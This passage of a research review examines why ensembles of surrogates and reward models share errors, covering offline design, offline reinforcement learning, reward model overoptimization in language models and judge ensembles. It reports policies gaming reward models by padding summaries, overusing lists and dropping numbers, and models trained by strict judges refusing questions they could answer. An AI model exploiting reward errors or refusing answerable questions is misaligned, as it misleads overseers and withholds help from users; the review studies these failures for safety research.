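Kolli reports the true quality of the designs but not how much each member overestimated it. A brief search turned up no study that measures every member's overestimate at the optimized designs, though one may exist. These overestimates would be easy to measure for the eight-letter DNA problem, because a table lists the measured values of all 65,536 sequences. Without such measurements, the evidence that shared errors cause failures in offline design remains indirect.

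### Does it help to predict only the ranking?

A surrogate doesn't have to predict values accurately if it puts the designs in the right order. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) argues for training surrogates to rank designs directly, and notes that ensembles and regularization had not eliminated overestimation. But an error that all the members share can still change the order if it differs from one design to another.

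In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They used a standard test function with three peaks and trained only on the worst 60% of the designs. A surrogate trained with squared error failed to recover all three peaks, while one trained to separate the best known designs from the rest found them. Every method made ranking errors more often as the comparison included designs further from the data.

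Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid excessive optimism if the best designs are too far from the data. Their theorem doesn't quite prove this, because it shows only that the upper limit on the ranking error rises with distance, and the actual error could still be small. Afrin and Shihab's identification limit supports the conclusion more directly, because predictions alone can't rule out a large shared error where there are no measurements.

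### When disagreement falls again

A penalty on disagreement works even less well if disagreement shrinks on inputs extremely different from the training data. Feng (2022), in *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, found this shrinkage with records from a factory that makes worm gears for car steering. The ensemble had five conditional generative adversarial networks. Each network generates many possible results for the given machine settings and surrounding conditions, so it predicts a distribution instead of a single number.

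Feng replaced some of the seven inputs with random values. Disagreement between the networks rose until three inputs were random and then fell as more were randomized, but the spread of each network's own results kept rising. Feng conjectures that it is hard for the networks to differ when each is already highly uncertain, and cites a similar finding by Xia and Bouganis for images.

The way Feng measured disagreement may explain part of the decline. The measure, the squared Hellinger distance, depends on how little two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with standard deviation $s$ whose means are $\delta$ apart, it is

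$$H^2 = 1 - e^{-\delta^2/(8s^2)}.$$

If $\delta$ doubles from 2 to 4 while $s$ rises from 1 to 4, the distance falls from 0.39 to 0.12, even though the average predictions have moved apart. So a smaller distance does not necessarily mean that the networks have converged on the same answer.

Feng then trained control policies on data from a simulated industrial plant. The data came from a cautious policy that had tried only a narrow range of settings.

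| Policy | Average total reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The cautious policy that produced the data | −216 |
| Trained without a penalty | −436 |
| Trained with a limit on disagreement only | −344 |
| Trained with a penalty on each network's own uncertainty only | −223 |
| Trained with both | −201 |

Limiting disagreement reduced the damage, but the resulting policy was still much worse than the one that had produced the data. With data from a random policy, limiting disagreement did not help. Feng's combined method did best in both cases, but it needs members that predict their own uncertainty. Kim and colleagues conclude more generally that basic ensembling is inadequate for offline optimization. They want researchers to test uncertainty estimates separately, since a better final design may also come from a better optimizer or luck.

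### Members that learn from a common target

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier actions. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the record gives the immediate reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A network $Q(s,a)$ learns to predict the total future reward, and the policy $\pi$ learns to choose actions with high predictions. Since the record doesn't contain that total, the network learns to match a target,

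$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The target depends on the network's own prediction for an action that may not occur in the data. The policy favours overrated actions, and each overestimate enters the targets for earlier states.

Many algorithms try to prevent this by training all members on one cautious target, such as the mean of their predictions minus the standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that sharing a target can have the opposite effect. Every member learns any error in the target, and their later disagreement no longer reflects how uncertainty builds up over several steps.

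For very wide networks, the difference comes down to the order of two operations. Let $\delta$ be the random deviations of a member's predictions at the next states, and $B$ the weights with which training carries them back to earlier states. The adjustments to the predicted value are

$$\text{separate targets: } -\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\delta)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared targets: } -B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]}.$$

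The adjustment can be positive with shared targets, because some of the weights in $B$ may be negative, but never with separate targets. Suppose that two uncorrelated deviations have standard deviations of 1 and 4, and that their weights are 1 and −0.5. Separate targets lower the prediction by $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$. Shared targets change it by $-(1 - 2) = +1$, which raises the prediction even though the adjustment is intended to lower it.

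Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random datasets and excluded those for which the calculation would diverge. In 221 of them, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one prediction.

Another comparison of the two approaches used mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, learning only from recordings of runs along arbitrary paths. With shared targets, the robot failed completely, whether the ensemble had 4 members or 64. With separate targets and 64 members, it scored 73 and 71 on the two hardest tasks, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method. The two programs differed by only two lines of code. Ensembles whose members shared most of their weights failed under most settings.

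A penalty on disagreement can therefore work well in a difficult optimization problem if the members learn separately. But the penalty had to be severe, at four or eight standard deviations in the maze tasks, which would make sense if the disagreement was much smaller than the error. In seven of the nine maze tasks, the best version with 64 members also used a second safeguard, which lowers the predictions for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a safeguard necessary when the data contained few poor actions, because an ensemble can't predict the value of poor actions without examples of them.

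### Adversarial examples that transfer

Research on adversarial examples provides more direct evidence that a search finds shared errors. An attacker alters an image step by step to make one network misclassify it, then tests the image on a second network not used in the search. If the second network also misclassifies it, the search has found an error that both networks make.

Researchers had documented this many times by 2022. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training data, between architectures, and even to other kinds of machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested two copies of an image classifier that, like members of a deep ensemble, differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. When the attack could change each image more, a larger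 share of the attacks that fooled one copy also fooled the other.

The random starting weights seem to matter little. *TREND* (2020) trained ten networks of one design from different seeds and counted the adversarial images that transferred. The average was 8,166, with a standard deviation of only 104. The training algorithm and architecture made more difference. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) found that, across networks with unrelated starting weights, the most damaging changes to an image began to point in similar directions after the first few training steps, before the networks' accuracy had improved.

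Transfer is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, tested 1,000 images per attack method on networks of four other architectures. Most attacks aimed at a chosen class transferred less than 0.5% of the time. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) likewise cites a large study in which such attacks did not transfer between architectures. Networks of different designs may therefore fail on the same image but give different wrong answers, so an ensemble of them would show disagreement.

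A surrogate that predicts one number can only be wrong by predicting too high or too low, so ensemble members' errors can coincide more easily than in a classifier with hundreds of classes. But an optimizer exploits errors in one particular direction, and attacks on classifiers don't show how often members overrate the same design.

These attacks also searched for errors in a single network, with no reward for finding errors that other networks shared. When an optimizer maximizes an ensemble's mean prediction, the errors that all members share raise that mean the most. The optimizer can also change a design far more than an attacker can change an image, because the image must still look the same to a person.

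## What happened when language models were optimized against ensembles of reward models?

Two studies from late 2023 tested whether a policy can still overoptimize when several reward models score its answers instead of one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) found that cautious ways of combining the scores nearly eliminated overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced it, but that policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared.

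### A large reward model in place of people

Detecting overoptimization requires knowing how good an answer really is, and asking people to rate every answer would cost too much. Coste and colleagues instead followed *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and treated the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on its choices. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

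Each ensemble had five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on identical data, so it was a finetune ensemble. The team combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The last two methods are conservative because they give a lower score when the models disagree.

In the best-of-n test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Researchers usually measure how far such a selection departs from the original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the selected answers have the same distribution as ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is about

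$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 8.4 for $n$ = 12,500. With either conservative score, the team saw no overoptimization even at this extreme. With the mean, true quality did eventually fall when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so that the policy receives

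$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives this answer and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability before training. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With $\beta$ = 0.01, they prevented it at no noticeable cost. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also held back real improvement.

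Larger reward models and more training data also helped, and using an ensemble improved results further. Optimizing against the ensemble's conservative scores worked better than optimizing against a single reward model, even when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

### Five pretraining runs with five fine-tunings each

Gleave and Irving had suspected that sharing a pretrained model makes ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a family of Google language models, five times at each of three sizes. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

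In two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. In the third, summarizing news, they learned to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table shows their average accuracy on familiar data, in percent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant answers | Factual consistency |
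|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

These figures alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one of the 25 models to another. The models differed when one chose the best of n answers and the others scored its choice. Reward models with the same pretraining as the chooser gave the chosen answers clearly higher scores than reward models from other pretraining runs did. The team concluded that models with the same pretraining overestimate the true quality of each other's choices. The gap remained in larger models. In both tasks with human preferences, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

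As a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, different reward models ranked its answers less similarly, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on disagreement between models, because the disagreement grew as the policy's answers became less like the reward models' training data. But comparing these 25 models can't reveal an error they all share.

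Before building ensembles, the team had to solve a technical problem. Human preferences determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add any constant $C(x)$ to its scores for prompt $x$ and still predict the same preferences:

$$\big(r(x,a) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,b) + C(x)\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

If the members' scores are offset by different constants, the minimum, median and spread of those scores are meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

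They then compared ensembles of five. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, they used a larger T5 reward model to compare a summary selected by best-of-n with an ordinary one from the same policy. The selected summary won 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with an average single model. Compared with the single model, the finetune ensemble lost about 14% less often and the pretrain ensemble 32% less often.

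The method of combining the scores mattered little. The mean usually did best or nearly so, and conservative scores did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. In best-of-n, ensembles still beat single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles significantly outperformed finetune ensembles on Reddit summaries but not on assistant answers.

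Under reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and in many cases with finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size. Evaluation by PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than the T5 model's scores did, which suggests that the T5 model shared some of the reward models' errors.

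### Exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the answers the policies had learned to write, and found five ways in which these answers had moved far from both the original policy's answers and the human preference data. Pretrain ensembles did not prevent any of these shifts.

The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so people had shown no preference for them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Copying from the post, measured by the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, also doubled. When the policy was trained for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could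 be wrong but were also less informative.

The members were not equally prone to all of these errors. When policies were trained against a single member, lists made up about 50% of their outputs for only three of the five members. The ensemble policies in this analysis were trained against the mean score, so a more conservative way of combining scores might have resisted lists better. For factual consistency, every member produced the same drift towards short summaries with few numbers. Ensembles also did little to improve measured quality on that task, and pretrain ensembles had hardly any advantage over finetune ensembles. The team suspects that all the reward models for that task reward the same simple strategy.

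According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, where the training examples lie. Reinforcement learning can move the policy's answers far from this boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

Summary length shows how this can happen. If people slightly prefer longer summaries within the usual range, a reward model fits their choices better if it rewards length somewhat. Suppose that five ensemble members add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every 100 extra characters. If a policy adds 1,000 useless characters, the mean score rises by 10 points and the standard deviation by only 0.7. The policy therefore gains 10 points under the mean, 9.3 under the mean minus the standard deviation, and 9 under the minimum.

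### Why did the two studies reach different conclusions?

The type of ensemble can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues got their better results with finetune ensembles, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker type.

A more likely reason is that the experiments judged answers by different standards. The gold model is itself a language model fine-tuned to score answers. If it overrates lists, the smaller reward models learn to do the same from its labels, and a policy that writes more lists scores higher with the gold model. The experiment therefore counts only the errors that the small reward models make in imitating the gold model, not the gold model's own errors in predicting what people prefer. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and also examined the answers.

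The kind of labeling mistake may also matter. Coste and colleagues added mistakes artificially. If such mistakes follow no pattern, ensemble members probably fit them in different ways, and a conservative score can filter out the resulting individual errors. Some of the error may still be shared, because all the members saw the same wrong labels. Human mistakes are more regular. People who compare answers often rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness, according to *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a paper on combining reward models. Every member can learn to favor these same features.

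The studies also differ in how long the policies trained. In most experiments, Coste and colleagues trained each policy for a fixed 3,000 steps and tracked quality along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to completion for each penalty strength. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that distance from its starting point. It may therefore not have found every exploit.

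The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models. Coste's experiments pushed best-of-n much further, but the exploits that survived Eisenstein's ensembles came from reinforcement learning, where Coste's ensembles also needed help from the penalty. The teams still disagree about whether a small penalty is enough to deal with the remaining exploits, and the gold model can't be used to settle that for errors it shares with the ensemble.

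*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later gave ensembles limited theoretical support. It proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one, the improvement from optimizing it carries over to true quality. It also derives how quickly this happens as reward models are averaged. But shared errors limit how much averaging can help, as in Afrin and Shihab's best-of-n bound. The theorem measures closeness on the original model's answers, so errors on answers that model rarely writes contribute little to the distance, even though training can make those answers common.

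### Cheaper ensembles on one base model

Pretraining five models costs too much for most developers, so in 2024 several teams looked for cheaper ensembles. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gave each member its own small set of LoRA weights, added to a shared base model. Different random starting weights alone did not produce satisfactory uncertainty estimates, probably because the members were too similar, so the method adds a training term that pushes their LoRA weights apart.

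The three ensemble members in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) shared even more of their network, differing only in the last layer, called the head. A larger gold model rated a policy trained against the lowest of the three scores about as highly as one trained with three separate reward models. This may mean that three heads provide enough variety, or that fine-tuning three separate copies adds little. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

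Ramé and colleagues averaged the members' weights instead of their scores. This works because reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay in the same basin of the loss, and the averaged network takes no more compute to run than one member. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the win rate doesn't reflect errors in the labels. Overoptimization still occurred, but it began later than with a single model. Averaging ten models delayed it further without raising the best quality reached.

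Ramé and colleagues analysed a simple model to explain the improvement. In it, each fine-tuning run learns feature $j$ of the data with probability $p_j$. With infinitely many members, averaging their scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$, while averaging their network weights gives it a weight proportional to $p_j^2$. The weight of a peculiarity that 30% of runs learn drops from 0.3 to 0.09, but a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1. Averaging network weights therefore suppresses individual errors more strongly but leaves shared ones in place. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model favours long summaries, their average probably will too. The averaged network also returns only one score, so the user can no longer use disagreement between members as a warning.

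### Do reward models disagree where they are wrong?

Ensemble members can share nearly all their weights and still score the same answer differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained one reward model, froze everything below its head, attached nine more heads, and then trained all ten on about 50,000 comparisons. On each of four sets of test answers, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

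Banerjee and colleagues regard this as meaningful disagreement about preferences, but unfinished training could also explain it. All ten heads received the same 2,048 features, so long enough training on 50,000 comparisons should bring them to nearly the same weights. But the heads trained on only half the data, for 2,060 steps with a step size of 0.00001. The optimizer could therefore move each weight by only about 0.02, which is often roughly the size of random starting weights, so much of the disagreement may be left over from the random start.

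Disagreement of this kind needn't be larger where the scores are wrong. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare disagreement with error, so their experiment doesn't show whether the two are related. Gleave and Irving compared them for summaries and found only a weak correlation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that disagreement may be more informative for open-ended questions, but their calibration tests don't show that it identifies which scores are wrong.

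Banerjee and colleagues also used the disagreement in training. They replaced the fixed penalty strength $\beta$ with the variance of the ten scores, so the policy had to stay closer to its starting point on answers where the heads disagreed. They trained 80 small policies this way and 80 in the ordinary way, then judged them with a larger reward model. Only 5% of the policies trained with the variance penalty ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% of the others. Average quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

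This reduction in risk is useful, but the disagreement may not be its cause. The ordinary policies were trained with a penalty strength of 1, and the average variance on the test answers was above 4. If the variance was similar during training, the new penalty was about four times as strong, and a stronger penalty alone would make policies stay closer to the original model and vary less. A control group with a constant penalty of the same average strength would separate the two explanations. The mathematical argument for the method also relies on the assumption that each score equals the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, which rules out shared error.

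Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that disagreement and overoptimization rise together. They prepared three versions of a policy with increasingly strong penalties for leaving its starting point, then optimized each against the mean of three reward models. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, average disagreement among the reward models was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the study's measure of accumulated damage was 31, 43 and 146.

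If this pattern were general, disagreement would be a useful warning during training, but the evidence is very weak. Three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The damage measure adds up the periods in which reward had risen more than accuracy, relative to their starting values, but for most of training accuracy had risen more. Sahoo and colleagues also did not test whether the reward models disagreed on the particular answers they overrated.

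### Judges from different developers

An ensemble can also fail when its members do not share a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models, each from a different developer, that a solution was good. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the policy itself, and training may have made it more lenient towards its own solutions, so the result does not clearly prove that the other three shared an error.

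Shared errors can also make judges reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. The judges were other language models without an answer key. At their usual threshold they accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made each judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training.

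The strict judges were especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that Llama answered correctly, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training with this judge, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

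To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 training answers. Llama refused 5% of the other former-state capitals when all 12 counted as correct, and 90% when all 12 counted as wrong.

Four of the judges, each from a different developer, mostly rejected the same correct answers. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. That figure would be only about 50% for judges that each rejected about half of the correct answers independently.

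A majority vote of five judges therefore gave no protection. It rejected 11 of the 12 training answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama refused 95%, compared with 0% and 2% after training with an answer key. Yet the vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better overall than the individual judges did, so a developer who tested it on ordinary questions would have had good reason to choose it.

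Strictness accounts for part of the loss. When Yue and Vance rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the models abstained as much as they did with single strict judges, Qwen refused 19% of the former-state capitals and Llama 50%. A looser majority vote might have done less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train models with one. At one looser setting, the vote rejected only two of the 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges that accepted as many wrong answers rejected four to eight. Models trained with single judges that rejected two or fewer of the 12 lost at most 12% of the capitals, but those whose judges rejected four to six lost anywhere from 5% to 65%.

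Developers would not have noticed the damage from the overall figures, because the models trained by strict judges abstained about as often as models trained with random rejections and lost about as many known answers in total. Yue and Vance saw it only when they counted refusals separately for each kind of question.

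## What makes members fail differently, and at what cost?

Mixing activation functions or pretraining members separately can make their errors less alike, but neither method controls where the members will differ. Methods that build differences into the training itself can produce more disagreement on novel inputs. That disagreement is a useful warning even if the shared error stays the same, but some of these methods also make the ensemble's predictions worse.

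### A fixed random function for each member

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each member a companion network with random weights that training never changes. Member $k$ then predicts

$$f_k(x) = g_k(x) + \beta\,p_k(x),$$

where $g_k$ is an ordinary trainable network, $p_k$ is the fixed random one and $\beta$ sets its scale. Training adjusts $g_k$ until the sum fits the data.

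Suppose the correct value for a training example is 4, and the fixed functions of two members return 1 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn to output 3 and 6, so both members predict 4. On a novel input, the fixed functions might return 2 and −3. If the trainable networks still output 3 and 6, the members predict 5 and 3. The members still disagree away from the data because each trainable network learns to compensate for its own fixed function only where there are examples.

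Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this method draws exact samples from the models that remain plausible given the data. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, so the evidence for using the method with them is experimental.

The experiments were about exploration, in which an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they earn a reward. If an agent has never received a reward, all members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. This shared error gives the agent no reason to look further. With random functions, at least one member is likely to predict a positive value for a situation the agent hasn't seen.

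In one test, the agent moved down a square grid, one row per step. Each step to the right carried a small penalty, and the agent earned a reward only if it moved right at every step. On grids of up to 60 rows, the learning time of 20-member ensembles with random functions grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Ensembles without random functions failed on the larger grids, as did ensembles whose training pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values.

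Random functions can therefore keep members from sharing an error, but exploration is an easier setting than most because the agent can correct its mistakes. When a member wrongly predicts a high reward, the agent tries that option and observes the actual reward. A designer who works from a fixed dataset can't do this. How much the members disagree also depends on $\beta$, the scale of the random functions, which the user has to choose. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses an ensemble of 100 such networks, treats this scale as a measure of how uncertain the user is before seeing data. Because the random functions largely cancel in the average of a big ensemble, they do little to correct an error in the mean prediction.

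### Straight lines or waves

The kind of random function also matters. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, 2026) point out that the usual choice, a small random ReLU network, is almost a straight line over the range of a typical problem. A trainable network that cancels a straight line at two clusters of examples usually cancels it between them too, so the members agree there.

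Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU network with a sum of random waves,

$$p_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and shifts $b_i$. A length scale determines how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values at them become unrelated.

They tested the idea on eight standard regression datasets. From each, they removed the middle third of the data along one input variable, then checked whether they could use the spread to distinguish badly predicted points in the gap from familiar points. A detection score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

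| Source of the spread | Detection of badly predicted novel points | Correlation between spread and error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks trained on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU functions | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random waves | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The figures for random waves come from the length scale that gave the best detection. Random waves were better at detecting novel inputs, but the plain ensemble was better at showing how wrong a prediction was. This makes sense because Diaz-Bone and colleagues used no labels to train the networks that cancel the random functions. The resulting spread, like the disagreement of infinitely wide ensembles, can't reflect how hard the true function is to predict.

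A separate network predicted the values, so the extra spread could not make those predictions worse. Choosing the length scale remains a problem. For exploration, the team chose between scales of 1 and 7.5 by trying several on each task, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do.

### Pushing members apart

Training can also drive members away from one another directly. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, measure the similarity of two members with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ by

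$$k(w_i, w_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ sets the range of the effect. Each training step then combines a move that fits the data with a push that lowers this similarity.

Different weights don't guarantee different predictions. Anyone who reorders the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gets a network with different weights and exactly the same output. Repulsion can act on other properties instead. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists the members' internal features, the gradients of their predictions and the predicted functions themselves. The last option is still in use. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) writes the update for member $i$ as

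$$\nabla_{f_i}\log p(f_i \mid D) \;-\; \mathcal{R}\Big(\big\{\nabla_{f_i} k(f_i, f_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

The left term pulls the member's predictions towards the data $D$. The function $\mathcal{R}$ combines the pushes away from other members' current predictions.

A computer can compare ensemble members only at a finite list of inputs, and the choice of inputs determines where the members will differ. Training examples are a poor choice because members that have learned the correct labels give nearly identical outputs on them. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) shows this for eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10 training images. To find disagreement, Nam and colleagues altered each image very slightly in a direction that strongly changes one network's output. They used the altered images to train a smaller network to reproduce the ensemble's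 diversity, but these images are still close to the training data.

### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

If a user has unlabelled examples of the novel inputs that matter, training can reward disagreement on exactly those. With a set $U$ of such inputs and a measure of disagreement $D$, the objective to minimize is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{training error of } f_j \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in U}\big[D(f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x))\big].$$

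Nearly all of the 100 copies of BERT made the same mistake on passive sentences. Given unlabelled passive sentences, training could push one member to follow the word-overlap shortcut and another to abandon it. Two members that give different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be wrong, so a few labels would then be enough to tell which to trust. With numerical predictions, both can be wrong. For example, one network may predict 6 and another 8 for a protein whose true value is 2.5.

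Developers may not have the right inputs in advance. A hospital may have plenty of unlabelled scans from a new machine, but nobody can collect designs that an optimizer has yet to propose. A developer could run the optimizer, add its candidates to $U$ and train again. The members would then disagree on those candidates because they were trained to, whether or not the original prediction was right.

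### Members with different slopes

An optimizer that follows gradients takes small steps, so another approach is to make the members' gradients differ. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of member $j$'s prediction at $x$. After a short step of length $s$ in direction $v$, its prediction changes by about $s\,g_j \cdot v$. If the members agreed at $x$, the variance of their predictions after the step is therefore about

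$$s^2\,\mathrm{Var}_j(g_j \cdot v).$$

If all the members' gradients are the same, the search can raise the predicted score without making the members disagree, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't slow it.

In the earlier example of summary length, all five reward models added about 1 point per 100 useless characters, so they barely disagreed when a policy added 1,000. If training had spread these slopes out to −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean would still rise by 10, but the standard deviation would rise by 14 instead of 0.7. The mean minus the standard deviation would then fall by 4, so the policy would have no reason to pad its summaries. In offline reinforcement learning, where Ghasemipour's ensembles needed severe penalties, a milder penalty or a smaller ensemble might be enough if the gradients were more varied.

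But members that have correctly learned what makes an answer better should also have similar slopes. A training penalty that forces the slopes apart affects shared knowledge as well as shared error, so it would also block real improvements.

### When diversity spoils correct predictions

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues make the main objection to all methods that accept worse individual members to get more variety, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members, and tried four versions of an added term in the training objective that either rewarded or penalized differences between the members' predictions.

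| Training objective | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards diversity | Better than a standard ensemble in 73% of 86 cases | Worse in 61% of 134 cases, no significant change in another 29% |
| Penalizes diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 cases | Similar or better in 74% of 149 cases |

On ImageNet, a standard ensemble was 71.5% accurate and the one with the strongest reward for diversity 70.2%.

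The explanation starts from an identity. The loss of the averaged prediction equals the average loss of the members minus a term that measures how much they differ:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}.$$

More diversity helps only if the members don't get worse by a larger amount. Take four classifiers that each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and suppose that training for diversity lowers one of these probabilities to 0.50. With the usual logarithmic loss:

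| Probabilities of the correct class | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.181 | 0.039 | 0.142 |

Large classifiers are confident and correct on most images, and diversity on those images can only do harm. If one member assigns the correct class a lower probability, the others can't compensate, because their probabilities are already close to 1 and can't exceed it. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, which leaves more room for errors to cancel.

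Ideally, training would make the members disagree only where they are wrong. Abe and colleagues point out that a method able to do this would already be a perfect error detector. They found that a standard ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which training had increased diversity the most.

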